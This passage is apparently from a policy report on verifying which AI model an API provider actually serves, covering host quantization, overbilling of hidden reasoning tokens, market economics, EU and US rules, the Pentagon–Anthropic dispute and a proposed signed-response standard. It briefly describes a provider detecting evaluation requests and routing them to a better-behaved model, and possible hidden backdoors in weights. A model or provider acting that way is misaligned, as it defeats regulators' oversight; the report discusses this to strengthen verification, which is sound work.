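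Model developers have also checked the companies that host their models. Moonshot, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, found "widespread" differences between its own API and other companies' versions, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now publishes tests for hosts, including one that uses long answers to expose quantization and KV cache faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. Moonshot also lets hosts try new models before release and plans a public leaderboard.

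Hosts often serve models incorrectly without meaning to. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to match Moonshot's results using ordinary serving software. Moonshot's own API had made 1,286 calls to outside tools without a formatting error, but the developer's first attempt gave very different results. A host can also format every tool call correctly and still differ in other ways. In a November 2025 test reported in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Fireworks' endpoint made 1,703 tool calls, all correctly formatted, while Moonshot's own made 1,958.

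Gateways may have the strongest interest in better evidence, because they buy from many hosts and risk their own reputation. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of the gateway Glama wrote that it had dropped all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization." This is one operator's account, but it describes a customer that preferred to go without third-party hosts rather than buy from them unverified.

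None of this shows that developers swap their own models. Zhang and colleagues and Moonshot both used the developer's API as the standard of honest service, and Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights. A developer knows the right settings and has a reputation to protect, so mistakes and fraud are less likely. The monitoring study that found suspected changes at 29 endpoints found none at OpenAI's 19. But developers, like resellers, save money by quantizing, and Anthropic's three faults in 2025 show that a developer can serve its own model badly for weeks.

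### Paying for tokens nobody can see

Developers of closed models charge for the hidden tokens of reasoning models, and Guo and colleagues point out that a provider could report more of these tokens than the model wrote without changing the answer. Most hosts of open-weight models lack this opportunity to cheat.

If a model writes 4,000 hidden tokens and the provider bills for 5,000, the customer pays 5 cents instead of 4 at GPT-5's official output price of $10 per million tokens. Over a million such requests, the provider collects an extra $10,000 for no extra work. By contrast, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model still has to run that model.

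Response time only loosely limits how much a provider can pad a bill by overstating the token count. Speeds for GLM 5.3 on OpenRouter ranged from 25 to 224 tokens per second in late November, so a customer would have trouble telling whether a response took long because the server was slow or because it generated all the tokens billed. Testing the answers can't reveal the padding, since the right model produced them.

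Guo and colleagues show that overbilling is possible and profitable, but they did not measure whether any provider does it. Overbilling would be ordinary fraud, and the provider's own logs would record the true token count. Still, a customer concerned about model substitution has at least as much reason to want proof that the bill is correct. A proof that covered only the model would leave customers open to overbilling, which is the easier way to cheat.

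### Why good service may not earn more

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Zhang and colleagues see the same pattern in the resale of AI models, where the provider knows which model it used and the customer sees only a name and a price.

Suppose customers would pay $1 for a batch of answers from the full model and 50 cents for the same batch from a cheap substitute. The full model costs the provider 60 cents to run and the substitute 42 cents. If half of all providers secretly use the substitute and customers know this, they will pay the average value, 75 cents. An honest provider then earns 15 cents per batch and a dishonest one earns 33 cents. If fewer than a fifth of providers are honest, the price falls below 60 cents, and honest providers lose money on every batch and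 have to cheat or leave the market.

Providers and customers can both end up worse off if only the substitute remains. It sells for at most 50 cents, leaving them 8 cents of gain to share, compared with 40 cents from the full model. Proof of which model was served could restore the 40-cent gain by letting an honest provider charge for the full model.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why sellers might voluntarily offer proof of quality. Suppose three providers run a model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and customers value the results at $1.00, 80 cents and 50 cents. If all three stay silent, customers pay the average, about 77 cents. The 16-bit provider can earn more by proving its precision. Customers then know that the silent providers use 8 or 4 bits and will pay them only 65 cents, so the 8-bit provider proves its precision too. Customers can then infer that the remaining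 provider uses 4 bits.

Something like this has happened with unproven statements. Providers stated a precision for most of the OpenRouter endpoints that Mei and colleagues listed, including 4 bits for some. But proof has not spread the same way, because the argument depends on several conditions that don't hold here.

The theory's most basic condition is that a seller can stay silent but can't lie. Ordinary APIs don't meet it, because a provider can claim to serve any model at any precision. Zhang and colleagues report that several resellers displayed "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. A dishonest reseller can copy such a badge in minutes. Verifiable serving would make these claims much harder to fake, but a provider has to build it first, while the theory assumes that disclosure costs nothing.

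Pressure from customers also depends on their seeing a lack of proof as a bad sign. None of the large closed-model providers offers proof on its standard API, so a customer who distrusted every provider without it would have to avoid them all. Customers can't tell whether a provider is hiding something or just hasn't done the engineering, and many probably don't know that proof is possible.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers know their own quality and that buyers agree on what counts as better. But a provider may not know its own quality, as when Anthropic didn't realize at first that a compiler bug was corrupting its answers. Higher precision also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. In OpenRouter's *Z.ai* listing for October, one company's 4-bit GLM 5.3 endpoint scored 86.3 percent on the science test GPQA, while its 8-bit endpoint scored 84.2 percent. Customers might therefore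 not care about proof that a provider used more bits.

Offering verifiable serving also differs from selling a used car, where the seller proves the condition of one car on one day. The provider commits itself for every later response, including those it sends during an outage, so even an honest provider gives up some flexibility.

### The premium a provider would need

A simple calculation shows how much more a provider would have to charge. Let *P* be the price of a request and *c* the cost of serving it honestly. Let *o* be the overhead of verification, as a share of *c*, and *d* the hidden saving that the provider gives up, also as a share of *c*. If customers pay a premium *m* for proof, profit per request is

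*P* − *c*(1 − *d*) without proof

*P*(1 + *m*) − *c*(1 + *o*) with proof

The second is larger if

*mP* > *c*(*o* + *d*)

Suppose *P* is 1, *c* is 0.6 and *o* is 0.03, which is close to the overhead of attestation on a busy server. A provider that has been serving honestly has no hidden saving to lose, so *d* is zero and it needs a premium of 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8 percent. If a provider has been secretly saving 30 percent of its costs, *d* is 0.3 and it needs a premium of 0.6 × (0.03 + 0.3), or 19.8 percent.

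The provider could also keep its price unchanged and hope that proof attracts more customers. It would then need enough extra sales to make up for the smaller profit on each request.

| Hidden saving given up | Premium needed | Or extra sales needed at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% of costs | 7.8% | 20% |
| 30% of costs | 19.8% | 52% |

Similarly, overbilling raises the premium a provider would need for verifiable serving. If overbilling brings in an extra 5 percent of *P*, giving it up adds 5 percentage points to that premium.

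How much customers would pay for verifiable serving depends on how often they suspect substitution. Suppose a customer believes that one response in 20 comes from a substitute worth half as much. Proof that ends the swaps is then worth 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent of the price, to that customer. If costs are 60 percent of the price and verification adds 3 percent to them, an honest provider needs only 1.8 percent of the price to cover it and can accept the 2.5 percent. A provider that swaps one response in 20, and saves 30 percent of its costs on each, would also lose savings averaging 1.5 percent of its costs. It would need 0.6 × 0.045, or 2.7 percent of the price, and would refuse.

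In principle, a customer could learn something from which providers accept the offer. But the gap between 1.8 and 2.7 percent is tiny, and the calculation leaves out costs that could easily be larger than that gap. All the numbers are assumed, since providers don't publish their costs per request.

Engineering adds to the cost of verifiable serving. A team that costs $10 million a year equals 1 percent of sales for a provider with $1 billion in annual API sales, but 20 percent for one with $50 million. Small hosts have reduced this cost by sharing open-source software such as dstack. Large closed-model providers can spread the cost over more sales, but they have more complicated systems to convert.

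Liability also matters, because verifiable serving would expose honest mistakes as well as fraud. A provider's lawyers may prefer that nobody be able to show exactly how many responses came from a misconfigured server.

Lost flexibility can be the largest cost. If a provider has to keep a lightly used pool of special machines for attested requests, each request could use a third more hardware (*o* = 0.33), as in the earlier example. An honest provider would then need a premium of about 20 percent, the same as the provider with the large hidden saving, so a refusal to offer proof is weak evidence that a provider cheats.

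### When reputation may be enough

Most customers buy from the same provider month after month, so a provider caught cheating could lose future sales. In the example, an honest provider earns 40 cents on each dollar of sales, and one that secretly cut its costs by 30 percent would earn another 18 cents. If a provider cheats for one month, with a 10 percent chance that the customer finds out and leaves, its expected loss is 4 cents for each further month the customer would have stayed. Cheating therefore loses money if the customer would have stayed more than four and a half months. A large developer also risks its other products, its share price and the trust of its own staff, who would have to set up the cheating and keep it secret.

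A provider can lose business quickly when a problem becomes public. Vantage estimates that Phala's OpenRouter traffic fell from 31.7 billion tokens on November 10 to less than a million the next day, because of a security breach that outside researchers exposed. But a provider's reputation suffers only from problems people can discover, and customers would have a much harder time discovering 8-bit weights or a padded token count.

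Contracts give customers some protection. A large customer can demand a fixed model version, advance notice of changes, and the right to inspect records. The threat of a lawsuit then deters a provider that fears its employees might testify. But a customer who suspects a breach still needs some initial evidence, and a small customer on standard terms can't negotiate these protections.

The best argument against paying for proof is probably that customers can run their own tests. A company that uses a model to write code can count how many programs work. If the count falls, the company can complain or switch providers, whatever the cause. If a quantized model does the job equally well, the company has lost little. Tests also detect harm from bad settings and compiler bugs, which a valid attestation might miss. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* makes testing easier by letting a customer replay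 Moonshot's tool-calling test against any host, and OpenRouter publishes accuracy scores for many of its hosts.

Testing performance works less well when answers are hard to check, as in medical advice, when failures are rare but serious, or when the provider recognises the test. It also doesn't help customers who need to know which model answered, however good the answer was. In the 187 papers, for example, results were wrong about the named model if a reseller had substituted another, even one that performed just as well. The researchers have good reason to want proof, but they buy few tokens and often chose the resellers for their low prices.

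## What regulators and government buyers require

The main European and American laws that apply to AI models require companies to keep records, report some changes and tell the truth about what they sell. A provider can do all of that without giving anyone a way to check which model produced a particular response. For example, if a provider retrains a model in April, it can meet its record-keeping and reporting duties by documenting the change and telling the regulator. A customer who gets an answer in May still can't tell whether it came from the old model or the new one.

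### Documents and reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give a description of the model to companies that build products on it. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

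A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to update their documentation when they release a new version of a model, and to keep the old documents for ten years. The Code's documentation form has an entry for any available evidence of a model's authenticity. It suggests a secure hash for a model that customers download, and the endpoint's web address for a model sold as a service. An inspector can see from the address where the answers come from, but not which model produces them.

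The Act puts these duties on whoever develops a model and places it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification used more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantizing a model takes a tiny fraction of that, so most of the hosts and resellers where researchers have found signs of substitution have no duties under this part of the Act.

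California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a provider that bills for a new model while serving an older one may have already published compliant reports on both, and the substitution does not require another report because it deploys nothing new.

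### Deception law

Selling one model under another's name is probably already illegal in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which include any claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The Federal Trade Commission also expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A provider's own server logs would normally be a sufficient basis, and the provider doesn't have to show them to customers.

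The EU's directives on unfair practices towards consumers and on misleading advertising to businesses let a court or authority demand evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the seller can't supply it. Of all the rules in force, these come closest to requiring a provider to prove what it served. But they apply only once somebody has brought a case, and a customer needs some grounds for suspicion to bring one.

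Whether a provider has deceived anyone also depends on what it promised. If its terms allow it to route requests to other models, doing so may not be deceptive.

### Finance and medicine

US brokerage firms must keep their business communications for years, either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a complete audit trail. This includes letters to clients that a model wrote. The rule protects these records against later tampering, but not against errors already in them when they were filed, such as a wrong model name that the API reported and the firm filed with the letter.

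The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives financial firms a more useful right. When a bank relies on an outside technology company for a critical function, the contract must let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit that company. A bank could use this right to demand samples for re-execution. But the law doesn't specify what evidence the supplier has to keep, and a supplier that recorded nothing about individual responses would have little to provide.

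Medical device makers have the strongest legal reason to want proof of which model an API is serving. In the United States, a maker needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the Food and Drug Administration has approved a plan for such changes in advance. Quality rules also require makers to get, where applicable, a written promise from suppliers to give notice of changes. These duties fall on the device maker, not the API provider. If a provider changed its model without notice, a maker whose diagnostic tool relies on that model could unknowingly sell a device that the agency never cleared. Makers can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own machines, which may be why they haven't put much pressure on the large providers.

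### The tested model and the served model

Governments increasingly test models before release, and testing raises the question of identity in a sharper form. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to set up a process with three main parts:

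1. Officials run classified tests of a model's hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence. No clause ties the tested model to the one later served. Officials don't have to record a hash of the weights they tested, and the developer doesn't have to tell them about later training or compare the public version with the one officials tested.

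The model that officials test could easily differ from the one later released. The government gets access before the trusted partners do, and the public may wait longer still, which leaves time for more training. Officials measuring hacking skills may also want to test the model without the safety filters that the public version has.

Some of these differences between the tested and served models are intended, since a test is of little use if the developer can't fix the problems it reveals. Requiring the two models to be identical would therefore be a bad rule. It would make more sense for the developer to declare a fingerprint for each version and list what changed between versions, so that officials could decide whether to test again.

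The framework that agencies wrote under the order may contain something like this, but outsiders can't check. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

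The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models both before and after public release. Those agreements were better in one respect, because access after release lets officials repeat their tests on the public service and notice a large change. Officials would still have trouble detecting small changes, and the agreements did not provide for telling the public anything about the tests.

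The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluations of a general-purpose model, through an API or by other means, including access to source code. If the Commission used an ordinary API, a dishonest provider that recognised the requests could send them to a better-behaved version of the model. In 2015, US regulators exposed a similar scheme at Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test but polluted far more on the road.

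Orders to withdraw a model have the same weakness. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Customers could see that the names were gone, but not whether Anthropic was still serving the same weights under another name. There is no sign that it did. A less scrupulous company could, however, and officials would struggle to enforce the ban without a way to identify the model.

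### Government as a customer

A government can also impose a requirement by buying only from providers that meet it. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A similar memorandum could require attested serving, which would give large providers a financial reason to build it. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon alone was worth up to $200 million over two years.

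So far the Pentagon has sought control over models more than evidence about them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 guide that tells Pentagon contracting officers how to obtain the intellectual property rights needed to modify military AI systems, with or without the contractor's help. The Congressional Research Service quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that asks for national security systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A provider could satisfy that wording without proving which model produces its responses.

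The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how far a buyer can trust a model that someone else trains. Anthropic refused to drop its usage restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3. In a supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

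Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found in August that the government had backed away from its claim about remote access. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one, rather than updating it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use.

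In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority focused more on future versions of Claude than on the deployed one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made the same point at the May hearing. He said it hardly mattered whether one looked at the current model or the one everybody would need in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

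The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a company that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, sided with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that the ruling creates uncertainty for other technology suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

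Attestation could have settled some of this. The table is an inference from how the technology works and not something that either court decided.

| The Pentagon's worry | What attestation could show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic secretly changes the deployed model | Nearly everything: new weights would have a new hash |
| Anthropic switches the model off remotely | Which code is running, so that a reviewer can look for a way to do it |
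| The weights contain a hidden bias or backdoor | Nothing, since a hash identifies weights without explaining them |
| The next version refuses certain tasks | Nothing until it exists, and then only that it is the version the Pentagon tested |
| Anthropic's terms forbid a lawful use | Nothing, because this is a question of contract |

Attestation is most convincing for the concerns in the table's top two rows, which the evidence in California had already rebutted. The appeals court's majority relied on the other concerns, so Anthropic would probably have lost even if it had offered perfect proof of what was running on Pentagon systems.

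The Pentagon is also better able than an ordinary API customer to check which model it is using. Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, so someone other than Anthropic controls the machines and can check the files. A civilian agency that uses a commercial API cannot do this. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith, but the episode shows that differences between versions sold under the same name can affect a public agency's work.

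### A proposed standard for signed responses

Regulators and buyers who wanted to require evidence would need a format to point to. Flores's Internet-Draft of August 2026 proposes one for signed responses, modelled on the systems that protect email from forged senders. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends a fresh random number with its request.
2. The provider signs a statement containing that number, the model's name, its own identity, the time, a hash of the request and the exact text of the response. The draft calls this a seal.
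3. The customer's software finds the provider's public key in a signed register, which also lists the endpoints that may serve the provider's models.
4. It checks the signature and the random number. The provider can also declare, in a record under its own internet domain, that it seals every response, so that a missing seal becomes a warning.

If a provider answers with a small model but signs the response as coming from its flagship model, every check still passes, because the key is genuine, the number matches and nobody has altered the text. The checks establish only who made the claim, just as a signed email can come from the domain it names and still contain false statements.

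A seal would still be useful against unofficial resellers like the shadow APIs. If OpenAI sealed its responses and a customer's software required the seal, a reseller couldn't pass off another company's model as GPT-5, because it wouldn't have the key. The hash of the request would also reveal whether the reseller had changed the prompt. Flores treats a mismatch as something to report rather than a reason to reject the response, since honest intermediaries add instructions too.

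In a deception case, a seal would settle what the provider had claimed, but the precision of that claim depends on the model name. The draft recommends, but does not require, that providers name a fixed snapshot of the weights, because a seal on a broader name shows at most that one of several variants answered. The draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

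### Agreements on the pace of AI development

The most demanding use for inference proofs would be an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. Cankaya designed his method of exact re-execution for this kind of agreement. He assumes that each side will comply only if monitoring is likely to catch cheating.

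A customer wants to know whether the right model answered, while an inspector would want to know whether the machines did anything else, such as training a new model in secret. Suppose a state declares that a data centre only serves existing models, and reports that its chips process requests in batches of 64. If they actually process 80 at a time, a fifth of the work is undeclared. A check that satisfied a customer would miss this work, because every declared answer could still come from the right model.

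Exact re-execution could expose a falsely declared batch size because batch size affects rounding. An inspector who reran a declared request under the declared conditions would usually get slightly different numbers, and with exact records there would be no innocent explanation for the difference. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, so a slightly false figure might pass one check, and the inspector would need many samples. The inspector would also have to know how much work the chips could have done in the time, and monitor the cables leaving the building so that no data came or went unrecorded.

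Secrecy is a bigger problem in inspections between rival states than in commerce. To rerun a request, the inspector needs the model's weights, which a state is unlikely to give to a rival. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights hidden, but a proof that an answer is correct doesn't show what else the chips were doing. The two states could instead put the checking machine in a room they both guard. A provider that kept records good enough for such an inspection would have everything a commercial auditor needs, but no government has yet given providers a reason to keep those records.
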